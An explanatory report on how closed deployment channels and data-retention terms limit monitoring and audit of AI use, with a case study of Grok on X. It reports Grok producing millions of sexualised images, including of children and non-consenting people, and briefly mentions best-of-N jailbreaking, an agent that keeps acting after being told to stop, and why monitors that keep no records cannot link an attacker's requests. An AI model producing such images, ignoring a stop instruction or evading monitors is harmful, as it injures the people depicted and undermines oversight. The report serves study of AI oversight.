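# Private deployment of AI systems and the limits of audit coverage

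## Who can see how an AI system is used

People and programs reach an AI system through many routes, called *deployment channels*. A chatbot may reply publicly on a social network, where anyone can read the answer. The same model may also draft letters in a paid app, sort claims for an insurer under contract, or write code inside the laboratory that trained it. A channel is *closed* when outsiders cannot observe its inputs and outputs, and almost every channel except the public feed is closed.

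Several parties may be involved in one channel. The *developer* is the company that trained the model, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. The *operator* runs the system in that channel, and may be the developer, a cloud company that rents out models on its own machines, or the organisation that uses the model. A *customer* is an organisation that uses a model under contract (EU law calls it the deployer). The operator keeps, or could keep, the *record* of use, which is any stored trace of it. A record may contain the full text of a prompt and its response, or only data about them, such as the time, the account and a misuse detector's score.

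Understanding what happens in closed channels requires knowing how much use goes unseen, who must keep records of it, and who can check those records. The answers depend on contracts, product settings and law, and the contracts and settings changed repeatedly during 2026.

### Public review, monitoring and audit

Researchers, journalists and ordinary users can review a public AI system without anyone's permission, by reading what it posts in public or by opening an account and testing it with their own prompts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent examination of the leading AI companies, observes that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Testers can see how a model answers them, but not what other people ask it.

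*Monitoring* is continuous checking of use by the operator or the developer. Typically, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) scans each request and flags suspicious ones, which employees may then review. The company doing the monitoring has direct access to requests and so can see far more than any outsider, but it has a commercial interest in the result.

An *audit* is an examination by a party independent of the operator, using stated criteria and covering a stated period and scope. Brundage and colleagues want audits in addition to monitoring because companies that check their own work have a poor record in other industries. They also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the software around it and users' behaviour change.

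An independent auditor might not examine how an AI system is used. OpenAI has completed a SOC 2 audit, a standard examination of a service company's controls, and cites it as confirmation that they match industry standards for security and confidentiality. An auditor can reach that conclusion without knowing what any customer asked a model to do.

### The path of a request

Suppose a nurse asks an app to summarise a patient's notes. A software firm built the app, and the model runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS) through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models from several developers. The text is first on the nurse's device and in the app, and the software firm can store it in its own database. The hospital may also keep a copy.

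The request then travels in encrypted form, and the machine that decrypts it doesn't have to belong to the company that runs the model. According to the documentation for OpenAI's API, the interface programs use to reach its models, the network company Cloudflare decrypts requests to OpenAI's American and European regional addresses.

The cloud host can hold two separate copies of a request and its response. One belongs to the customer, who can switch on a log that stores both in full, with the time, the account and the caller's identity. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* states that the log is off by default and captures only calls through one of Bedrock's endpoints, the addresses to which programs send requests. Calls through a second endpoint are not logged, so a hospital that had switched the log on could wrongly believe it was complete.

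Amazon keeps the other copy itself to detect abuse, and what it keeps depends on the model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps flagged traffic to OpenAI's models for up to 30 days, except for the gpt-oss family. For Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, though eligible customers are exempt until 31 December 2026. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon stores no content for Claude Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer picks. The developer does not receive the text in any of these cases, and Amazon's staff carry out any human review that the developer requires as a condition of access.

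If the software firm had used OpenAI's service directly, OpenAI, as the developer, would hold the copies. By default, OpenAI records prompts, responses and classifier outputs in an *abuse-monitoring log* and keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it. It separately stores whatever data a feature needs to work. A saved conversation is kept until someone deletes it, and a background job's response stays on disk for roughly ten minutes. Cached arrays of numbers, which save processing the same prompt twice, may stay encrypted on the local machines for up to 24 hours.

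While the model runs, the machine normally holds the text in readable form in memory. Confidential computing limits access to that text by running the model in an isolated hardware environment. The Russian-language report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) describes a closed test of such a service, Private Inference, which OpenAI began in November 2026 with a small group of companies.

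The model may also call outside tools, such as a drug database on another company's server, and that company's retention policy applies to the data it receives. So a single question from the nurse can leave copies with the software firm, the hospital, the cloud host and the tool provider, but none with the model's developer.

Some records of AI use don't include the text of prompts or responses. OpenAI, for example, collects account details, usage statistics and billing information, which it classifies separately from customer content. Under these definitions, a contract that forbids keeping prompts does not necessarily require deleting the evidence that a request was made.

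### The channels compared

Conversations in a consumer account are hidden from the public but not from the developer. OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors open ChatGPT conversations to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It says it logs every such access. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, saved chats remain until the user deletes them or a workspace policy removes them. Anthropic also lets users delete their chats, but under the policy in its *How long do you store my data?*, it may keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

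Anthropic keeps data from business use of the API for a shorter time. It deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days, though *How long do you store my organization's data?* lists the same two-year exception for flagged material. Under *zero data retention* (ZDR), a contract term for approved customers, the developer stores no prompts or responses after processing a request.

| Deployment channel | Who can see the content | Who holds the record | What an outsider can learn |
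|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts by a bot | Anyone | The platform, and anyone who saves a copy | The outputs, and the prompts if users post them publicly |
| Consumer account | The user; the developer's software; authorised staff and contractors for listed purposes | The developer, usually until the user deletes the chat | What users share and what the developer publishes |
| Enterprise account with 30-day logs | The customer; software and approved reviewers at the developer or cloud host | The developer or cloud host for up to 30 days, longer for flagged content; the customer if it keeps its own log | What the developer, host or customer chooses to publish |
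| Enterprise account with ZDR | The customer; the developer's or host's software while it processes the request | The customer, if it keeps a log; the developer only in narrow exceptions, such as images flagged as suspected child sexual abuse material | Perhaps that a contract exists; nothing about content unless the customer discloses it |
| Customer-held log | The customer; automated safety checks | The customer, in its own cloud account or under its own encryption keys | Nothing directly |
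| Restricted partner release | The partner; the developer or host as far as the contract allows | The partner, the developer or the host, depending on the contract | What the developer and its partners announce |
| Customer-run copy | The customer | The customer, if it keeps one | Nothing unless the customer discloses it; the developer is an outsider too |
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff | The developer | What the developer reports or shows to an auditor |

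One model can appear in several rows, and what people see in one row may mislead them about another. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cyber and biological topics, which let Anthropic offer it more broadly. A researcher who tests Fable therefore learns little about what a user of Mythos can obtain. Brundage and colleagues raise the same problem for systems that a developer uses only in-house or gives to selected customers with fewer guardrails.

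### Reasons for privacy and reasons for scrutiny

Most closed channels are closed for ordinary and defensible reasons. A hospital's prompts contain medical histories and a bank's contain account records, and both institutions must keep them confidential. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists financial records, health data, business plans and proprietary research among the material its customers handle. Law firms are also concerned about legal privilege, which protects communications between lawyer and client from compelled disclosure but can lapse when a third party reads them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that, for such users, a promise not to train on their data is much weaker than a promise not to hold it.

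Independent evaluators can also need confidentiality to do their work. The ARC Prize Foundation tests AI systems on puzzles it keeps secret so that developers cannot train on them. When Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for Fable 5 in June 2026, the foundation declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed the questions.

Security is a different kind of reason not to store logs, since a thief can steal them and a court can demand them. In 2025, in the copyright suit that *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including those users had erased. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says that the order applied to individual ChatGPT plans, the Team plan and ordinary API customers, but not to Enterprise, Edu or zero data retention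 (ZDR) customers. The duty ended on 26 September 2025, though OpenAI said it would keep storing some user data from April to September 2025. This is a litigant's account of its own case, but OpenAI could not have handed over ZDR customers' text if it had never stored it.

The reasons for inspecting private use are just as concrete. Some misuse is invisible in any single request. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be detected only when software compares many requests. OpenAI adds the case of an AI agent that keeps acting after a user has told it to stop. Both companies have products to defend, so their claims deserve some caution. Still, Anthropic took a commercial risk with its retention rule, which took effect in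 June. In an August risk report cited in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, the company acknowledged that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule and that it could hurt the business if rivals did not follow.

The public also has an interest, which neither company's customers represent. Brundage and colleagues argue that the people who bear the consequences of these systems have little ability to examine or contest them. They hold that some safety information is rightly confidential, such as the details of how someone might use a model to build a chemical or biological weapon, so they favour secure access for auditors over general publication.

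Privacy and scrutiny conflict less than they first appear to, because some arguments for privacy, such as medical confidentiality, privilege and trade secrets, mainly concern who may read a text. A log under the customer's own control can respect them, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both designed systems in which software checks such logs and no employee of the developer reads them. The risks of theft and court orders are arguments against keeping any copy at all, and a customer-held log does not remove those risks. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company had said whether a suit against the AI company could reach logs on a customer's servers. It also points out that the developer's software has to unlock and read the data to scan it, wherever the data is stored, which the phrase "our employees can't see it" tends to hide.

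### Coverage

*Coverage* is the share of all use that a monitor, researcher or auditor can examine. Suppose a system's use is 60% consumer chats, 25% business accounts with 30-day logs, 10% zero-data-retention (ZDR) accounts and 5% internal deployment. An audit of every consumer chat covers 60% of use, and the auditor may learn nothing about the other 40%, even if the audit is flawless.

For an audit of a whole year, adding the business logs raises coverage from 60% to about 62%, not 85%. An auditor who arrives on the last day finds only the most recent 30 days of those logs, which cover 30/365 of the 25%, or about 2% of all use. This estimate assumes that use was even through the year and that no consumer deleted a chat. The older business records that survive will be mostly ones that a classifier flagged, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use.

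Coverage of the same channel also depends on who examines it. An automated monitor that reads each request in real time can cover zero data retention (ZDR) traffic, and OpenAI says that its existing safety systems do so, one interaction at a time. An auditor who arrives a month later can cover none of that traffic. High coverage by the monitor therefore does not imply high coverage by the auditor, and a company's public statement that it "monitors all use" does not show whether anyone else could ever check that use.

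Calculating coverage also requires a total. Someone who can see only the consumer chats can count them, but cannot work out that they make up 60% of use without knowing how much use there was elsewhere, and the operators have that number. The result also depends on the unit. A long task by an AI agent may process as much text as thousands of short chats, so the same audit can cover most of the conversations but a small part of the text.

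## When outputs move from a public feed to a private app: the Grok case

Outsiders could briefly count one kind of use of Grok, a chatbot on the social network X. From late December 2025, many X users asked it to turn photographs of other people into sexualised images, and it posted the results as public replies. X then restricted this public route in two steps. The standalone Grok app and website, which keep a user's images private by default, continued to produce such material. The public count fell, but outsiders could not tell how far total use had fallen.

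The same operator stood behind both channels. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, makes Grok and owns X.

### How the routes changed

Users could ask for an image by mentioning the Grok account in a post on X, and the answer appeared publicly. X also let users edit pictures that other people had posted. According to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025), this function had been in a press-and-hold menu in the mobile app, where it was hard to notice. By 26 December X had added a button to its web version that appeared when the mouse passed over an image. The separate Grok app and website were more permissive. According to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, xAI had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content there in August 2025.

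Use of the public account rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture of himself that Grok had made. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an analysis for *The New York Times*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) put Grok's output at 311,762 images in the nine days before, and at more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

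Grok's images first became harder to find on New Year's Day, when the Media tab on its profile, which gathers an account's pictures in one place, became unavailable, according to esports.gg's *How “Hey Grok” turned X’s AI into a sexualized free-for-all*. Grok's replies stayed public. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that Grok also posted, "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". Because the post came from the chatbot's own account, it is weak evidence of what xAI's engineers were doing.

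On 9 January (8 January according to Conger and colleagues), Grok began telling users on X that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. The limit had large gaps. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the standalone app still made images for people without a subscription. Tech Brew (2026), citing The Verge, reported that non-subscribers could still select a picture on X and click "Edit image". According to 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit*, the images that subscribers requested still appeared in everyone's feed. Most people therefore lost access to the most public way of making images but could still use the most private one, the standalone app.

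On 14 January X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that the block also applied to paying subscribers and that X had added some blocks by location.

The changes to the standalone service are less clear. Conger and colleagues wrote on 22 January that the restrictions did not extend to the app or the website. AI Forensics reported that people could still generate sexualised images of individuals with Grok on 20 January. But Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, wrote in October 2026 that xAI had blocked people from making or viewing images of real people in revealing clothing on the standalone service in January, after contact with the regulator. All three accounts could be true if the block came late in January, applied only in Britain or was easy to evade, but researchers cannot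 tell which from X's public feed.

### What outsiders counted

Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, made the first large count for AI Forensics. On 2 January, Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, without filtering for content, and used a language model to sort them by purpose. At least a quarter were requests for images. AI Forensics' later brief overstates this number by describing all 50,000 posts as image requests. A separate collection of 20,000 images came from requests by about 8,500 users.

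A few days later, Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a 24-hour analysis by Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher on deepfakes. The *Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, both released estimates on 22 January.

| Who counted | Period | Material | Classification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
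| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | An AI model; hand check of 100 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire; 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |
| Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours in early January | Images from the Grok account | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | Two AI models; hand review of a selection | At least 41% were sexualised images of women: 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
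| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million | AI-assisted | 65% sexualised: about 3 million; 0.5% showed children: about 23,000 |
| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 January | Repeat count on X | Minimal attire | Below 10% |

The percentages differ partly because the two counts used different categories. The *Times* counted only women and described its figure as conservative, while the CCDH counted men, women and children and included swimwear in its definition. The *Times* also measured its share on 1 to 7 January and applied it to a slightly longer period, assuming that the first and last days resembled the rest.

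The hourly figures are harder to reconcile. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reports that Oh classed 85% of Grok's images as sexualised, which implies a total of about 7,900 images an hour. The *Times* total works out at about 20,400 an hour over nine days that included Oh's. Either her day was unusually quiet or her collection missed more than half of the replies. According to Indicator, a publication on digital deception, the detection company Copyleaks saw roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December in the stream it observed, and called that estimate conservative. The CCDH's average was 190 sexualised images a minute. Such counts depend heavily on how much of the stream the counter can see, even when the whole stream is public.

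### The arithmetic of the CCDH estimate

The CCDH sample was random, so its extrapolation is the easiest to check. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the figures. Of the 20,000 images sampled, 12,995 (64.975%) were classed as sexualised. The published estimate of 3,002,712 sexualised images implies a total of about 4,621,000 images, so each sampled image represents about 231.07 on X. Multiplying the 101 sampled images classed as showing children by that factor gives the published estimate of 23,338.

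Sampling error alone makes both estimates uncertain. For the large category, the 95% interval runs from 64.3% to 65.6%, or from 2.97 million to 3.03 million images. The uncertainty is proportionally much greater for the small category. A count of rare events in a random sample has a standard error of roughly its square root, which is about 10 for a count of 101. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range of 81 to 121 images in the sample, and multiplying by 231 gives roughly 19,000 to 28,000 on X. The published figure of 23,338 therefore has a margin of error of about one fifth in either direction.

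That interval leaves out classifier error, which could matter more than chance. Suppose the software wrongly flagged one in 400 of the roughly 19,900 images in the sample that were not sexualised images of children. About 50 of the 101 flagged images would then be false alarms, and the estimate for X would drop to about 12,000. If the software instead made no false alarms but missed a third of the real cases, the sample would contain about 150, and the estimate would rise to 35,000. Checking every flagged image by hand would remove the false alarms but would not find the cases the software missed.

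The same kind of error barely changes the larger figure. If the software misjudged 5% of images in each direction, the measured share would be 0.95 times the true share plus 0.05 times the rest. A measured 65% would then mean a true share of about 67%, or 3.1 million images instead of 3.0 million. The finding that most of Grok's public images were sexualised is therefore robust, at least under the CCDH's broad definition, but the estimate of how many showed children is much less robust. Hand checks also need to be large to help. Bouchaud confirmed the main shares on 100 images, and a check of that size can estimate a share near one half only to within about ten percentage points.

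The total is a third source of error. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that third-party analytics services for X often have reliable data because they use the platform's own interface. But if such a service missed one image in ten, every extrapolated figure would be 10% too low. The CCDH estimate also leaves out some of the early use. Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine, gives 29 December as both the start of the CCDH's window and the launch of the feature, but Bouchaud's images go back to 25 December, and about half of them showed people in minimal attire.

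None of these figures measures consent. The CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its count of 3 million includes both altered photographs of real people and images that Grok produced from a text description alone. An AFP report carried by SpaceDaily noted that the CCDH had not said how many images lacked the consent of the people in them. The best indirect evidence is Bouchaud's. About 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person calling on Grok was not the author of the original post. This suggests that consent was often absent, but it can't be used to calculate how often, because the data cover every kind of request to Grok, including ordinary questions, and the author of a post is not always the person in the picture.

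### Why a lower public count does not mean less use

Each of these counts needed a list of images. Grok answered from a single public account, so the *Times* could get a total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, and the CCDH could draw a random sample. Researchers could also go back later to check whether X had removed the posts. The CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on 15 January. Outsiders can't do any of this with a private app, because they have no list of images to sample from and no total to use in scaling up the results.

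Even the public list depended partly on X's tolerance. Musk sued the CCDH in 2023 over its collection of data from X for earlier research. A court dismissed the case, and as of January 2026 an appeal was pending. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh, who heads technical research at the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, writes that X blocked the organization's research on such images.

The paywall reduced the number of images in the public feed, but some of that use may have continued elsewhere. According to AI Forensics, verified users accounted for 22% of image generations before the change and for virtually all of them afterwards. At that rate, verified users would have requested 220 of every 1,000 public images before the paywall. If they carried on as before and nobody else subscribed, the public count would fall to 220, a drop of 78%, without any change in what Grok would produce. The other 780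 requests might have stopped or moved to the standalone app, which was still free, and the public feed would look the same either way. If half of them moved, total use would be 610 images, a drop of only 39%.

The *share* of sexualised images is a better measure of X's safeguards because it does not depend on volume. It fell from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January, which AI Forensics took as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards. Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for the most common kind of edit after the mid-January block, which supports that reading. Some of the fall may reflect the change in who could ask, because by then almost all requests came from paying users. The measurement covers only Grok's public replies.

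### What shared links can establish

The magazine *WIRED* twice examined material from the private tool that people could reach through links. In January it worked with AI Forensics, which analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found nudity or sexual activity in the overwhelming majority. AI Forensics reported some material that appeared to involve minors to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organisation with official status under EU law for flagging illegal content. In June, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, *WIRED* went through hundreds of public Grok.com links and found dozens of sexualised images and videos of people who had not consented.

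Such links can prove that the tool produced a certain kind of output and give a minimum number of cases. They cannot give a rate, because users decide which conversations to share. Suppose that 90% of a set of shared conversations are explicit. If users are ten times as likely to share explicit conversations as others, about 47% of all conversations in the app are explicit. If embarrassment or fear of prosecution makes users a tenth as likely to share them, the figure is about 99%. An outsider who does not know how likely users are to share each kind of conversation cannot choose between these figures, even with more links.

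The two samples don't establish a trend either, because they came from different collections that may have had different biases. The January figure was a large majority of 2,000 conversations, and the June figure was dozens among hundreds of links. The material is also hard to date. Grok's site hides when an image was made, according to IBTimes UK. Some of the June material had appeared on X only days earlier, but a user can post an old image at any time.

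Other evidence from outside the public feed has similar limits. Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) describes forum users who shared illegal images of children and said that Grok had made them. Analysts at the foundation, a British organisation that works to stop child sexual abuse online, could confirm that the images existed, but the link to Grok rested on the users' claims. Testers who write their own prompts know which system made the images. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, a Reuters report, reports that Reuters had found Grok still generating sexualised images of people even when the user stated that the people shown had not consented. That is good evidence of what the system would do on the day of the test, but not of how many people asked for such images.

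### The argument over the paywall

X presented paid access as a way to hold users responsible. Rediff's *X blocks Grok from creating explicit images after complaints* (2026) reports that in mid-January X described the limit as an extra layer of protection for women and children. ForkLog reported that the aim was to hold people who misuse the tool accountable. X has subscribers' payment details, so it can in theory identify the person behind a request. This fits the company's wider position on user responsibility. TechSpot quoted an X spokesperson as saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

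Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that people can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods. He also objected that the approach may help find an offender after Grok has made the image but places no real limit on the model. The British government called the move "insulting" to victims and said it turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photographs users had altered, said many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. The 22% figure from AI Forensics partly supports her account, since it shows that paying users were generating many images before the paywall, although it covers images of every kind.

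Ajder's second objection is the stronger one. X's defence also concerns only what the company can see. With a paywall, the operator knows more about who is asking, but people outside the company can no longer see the requests that move to the app. Their protection then depends on how closely xAI monitors its own service. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reporting based on internal documents that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million late that year.

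### What regulators did, and where the cases stand

French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, according to AI Forensics' timeline. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to preserve all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok at about the same time. California's attorney general began an inquiry on 14 January. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores. Engadget reported on 22 January that neither company had done so.

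Both of the main European cases are still open, and both have had trouble reaching the private service. Ofcom stated in October that it had used its formal powers to gather extensive evidence on how X assessed risks, handled reports and made moderation decisions. Using those powers, it also found that some accounts without a completed age check could still see age-restricted pornography on X, a gap the company has since closed. Ofcom was now deciding whether X had broken its duties on illegal content. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe it had, it will issue a provisional decision, and X can respond before a final one.

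Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the standalone service because of gaps in how Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots. It has instead obtained restrictions there through "engagement" with SpaceXAI. Besides the January restriction on images of real people, the company has stopped users with British internet addresses from viewing, generating or sharing pornography with Grok's image tools. Ofcom says it will monitor these limits, but it has less power over this service than over X.

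In the EU, the dispute is over whether the standalone service falls under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. AI Forensics wrote in January that the Grok website and apps were outside the DSA, and that tighter enforcement on X could therefore leave the same capabilities available elsewhere. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, argues instead that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's own service or a related system, and that X should therefore have included it in its risk assessments. None of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and one called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle wants the Commission to rule that platforms cannot choose which integrated services to leave out.

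The Commission had not concluded its case when she wrote on 3 December. According to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*, only two companies have received DSA fines. One was X, but its €120 million fine came in December 2025, before the Commission's January order on Grok.

A different EU rule that took effect in the same week bans "nudifier" systems, which produce sexually explicit images that appear to show an identifiable person without that person's consent. The ban applies to the tool itself, so in principle it applies whether the images appear in a public feed or a private app. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* reports that the Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they protect users from such tools. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are a better answer than vigorous enforcement of the old ones. Regulators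 would need the company's records to learn how often people misused Grok's private service. The documents and data that X had to preserve may contain that number if they include logs from the app. The order to keep them expires on 31 December 2026.

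## Contracts that forbid keeping prompts

An order to preserve records, like the one the European Commission sent X over Grok, is useful only if the records exist. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the developer normally has no prompts or responses to preserve. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering ZDR on its strongest models so that it could look for misuse across many requests. Customers objected, and within three months the company had partly reversed the change.

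### Default retention

Besides the 30-day abuse-monitoring log, some features of OpenAI's API store text for the customer to fetch later. The Responses API, one interface for getting answers from a model, stores each answer for at least 30 days by default. OpenAI offers approved customers two ways to reduce what is kept. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps their text out of the log but lets features store what they need. ZDR also keeps text out of the log, and it turns off the storage of answers even when a customer's program requests it.

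Some records last much longer than the log. Anthropic's Compliance API gives an organisation access to records of its own staff's use. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company keeps the activity feed for six years and, by default, keeps transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines for the same period. The Compliance API does not capture local sessions under ZDR, so a firm that chooses ZDR also loses a record that its compliance staff could have used, unless it keeps one itself.

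### Who can have ZDR, and for what

Business customers have to ask for ZDR. OpenAI requires prior approval and makes approved customers responsible for making sure their users follow its policies. Anthropic enables ZDR for one organisation at a time, and a new organisation under the same account does not inherit it. Anthropic offers ZDR separately for Claude Code, its programming tool, to companies on the Enterprise plan. According to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, these companies' administrators cannot switch it on themselves. Neither developer offers ZDR on its individual paid plans. Their retention documents don't list the criteria for approval, so outsiders cannot use them to estimate how much traffic ZDR covers.

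OpenAI requires customers who want their text stored in Australia, Canada, Japan or India to first get approval for Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR. OpenAI's log therefore contains almost no text from these customers.

ZDR only works for requests that the developer can answer and then delete, so it does not cover features that need stored data. At OpenAI these include uploaded files, batch jobs (large sets of requests that run in the background), hosted agents and fine-tuning, which is further training of a model on a customer's own examples. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days and the containers in which Claude runs code for up to 30. It keeps files until the customer deletes them or they expire, and transcripts from its hosted agent service until the customer deletes them. An agent that works for hours usually needs a stored history, so companies that hand longer tasks to hosted agents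 will move more of their use outside ZDR.

A customer can accidentally lose ZDR coverage for some data, because Anthropic's API generally accepts a ZDR customer's request for an ineligible feature and stores the data under that feature's own rules. For organisations that use Anthropic's separate setup for American health records, the API instead rejects most ineligible requests with an error.

### What the companies keep anyway

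OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material. If its classifier flags an image, the company keeps that image for human review, even under ZDR. Anthropic can keep much more, because its two-year exception for flagged material also applies to ZDR customers. It may also keep whatever the law requires, including data under a legal hold (an instruction to preserve possible evidence). Even when it stores no text, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifier.

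OpenAI has instead reserved the right, under two terms, to withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for a particular model after written notice. Under Safety Retention, which it can use if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep text that its classifiers flag and have people read it. Under Private Retention, it stores the customer's text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure but rules out human review unless the law requires it. Anthropic's documentation mentions no advance notice for its two-year exception, so a customer may not know that a flagged session still exists.

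Which company holds a Claude customer's data also depends on where the customer buys the model. Anthropic handles the data on its own platform, including the version it sells through AWS, and in Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for renting models. Amazon handles it on Bedrock. Bedrock customers choose a retention mode for each region, and AWS blocks requests to any model that needs more retention than the mode allows. A customer that sets the mode to "none" in one region still gets each model's default in other regions. Some of Amazon's interfaces also have a "store" option for individual requests. Turning it off stops the customer from retrieving the answer later, but Amazon may still keep a copy for safety review.

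| | OpenAI API | Anthropic API | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default retention of text | Up to 30 days in the abuse-monitoring log | Up to 30 days | Depends on the model: nothing for Claude Opus 4.8, flagged traffic for most OpenAI models, all traffic for Claude Fable 5 |
| How a customer gets ZDR | Approval, then a setting for the organisation or a project | Approval for each organisation | A setting, if the model permits it; otherwise approval for each account and model |
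| What the company may keep despite ZDR | Images flagged as suspected child sexual abuse material | Flagged text for up to two years; data the law requires | Images flagged as suspected child sexual abuse material |
| Limits on ZDR for particular models | OpenAI may withdraw it from a customer after written notice | Not available for the strongest models without special authorisation | Customers need Amazon's approval, in coordination with the developer, for models that require retention |

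### One request and many

A check on a single request works under ZDR because software can run it while the request is still in memory. A classifier scores the prompt, and the service can then refuse the prompt, stop the answer partway or send the prompt to a weaker model. When AWS launched Fable 5, the safeguards sent harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and health to Opus 4.8 instead. AWS charged the lower Opus price for those requests, so a bill could show that the safeguards had intervened.

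A check like this is enough when a single item shows wrongdoing by itself. One example is hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with those of known illegal images. Of the 14,825 child-protection reports Anthropic counted for the first half of 2026, 12,614 (about 85%) came from hash matching. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images not yet on any list.

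API requests usually contain the whole conversation so far, so a check on one request can take earlier messages into account, but not other conversations or accounts. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Many people have good reasons to ask either question, but the combination is more suspicious.

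Bayes' rule shows how much the combination can matter. Suppose that for every attacker there are 10,000 ordinary accounts, so the prior odds that a given account belongs to an attacker are 1 to 10,000. Suppose also that the account sends a kind of request that attackers are twice as likely to send as ordinary users. The likelihood ratio is then 2, and each such request doubles the odds:

odds after *n* requests = (1 / 10,000) × 2ⁿ

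No request in the series is more suspicious than the others, but the probability that the account belongs to an attacker rises with each one. It is about 0.02% after one request, 9% after 10 (odds of 1,024 to 10,000), 62% after 14 (odds of 16,384 to 10,000) and 99% after 20.

A monitor that keeps nothing can't combine evidence across requests. Each suspicious request raises the odds that an account belongs to an attacker from 1:10,000 to 2:10,000, so the fourteenth leaves them no higher than the first. Making the monitor more sensitive doesn't help. Suppose the suspicious feature appears in 60% of attackers' requests and 30% of everyone else's, which also gives a ratio of 2. If the monitor checked one request from each of a million accounts, 100 of them belonging to attackers, and flagged every account that showed the feature, it would flag about 60 attackers and 300,000 ordinary users.

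The calculation assumes that requests are independent, meaning that once we know whether an account belongs to an attacker, one request gives no further information about the next. Real requests often aren't independent. A security tester hired to find a company's weaknesses may ask suspicious questions all day for one innocent reason, so the second question adds little evidence to the first. If the first request has a ratio of 2 and each later one only 1.2, the probability that the account belongs to an attacker is about 0.2% after 14 requests. Software that treated the requests as independent would give each one a ratio of 2 and report 62%. Cross-request detection can therefore produce confident false accusations, and someone has to check its flags.

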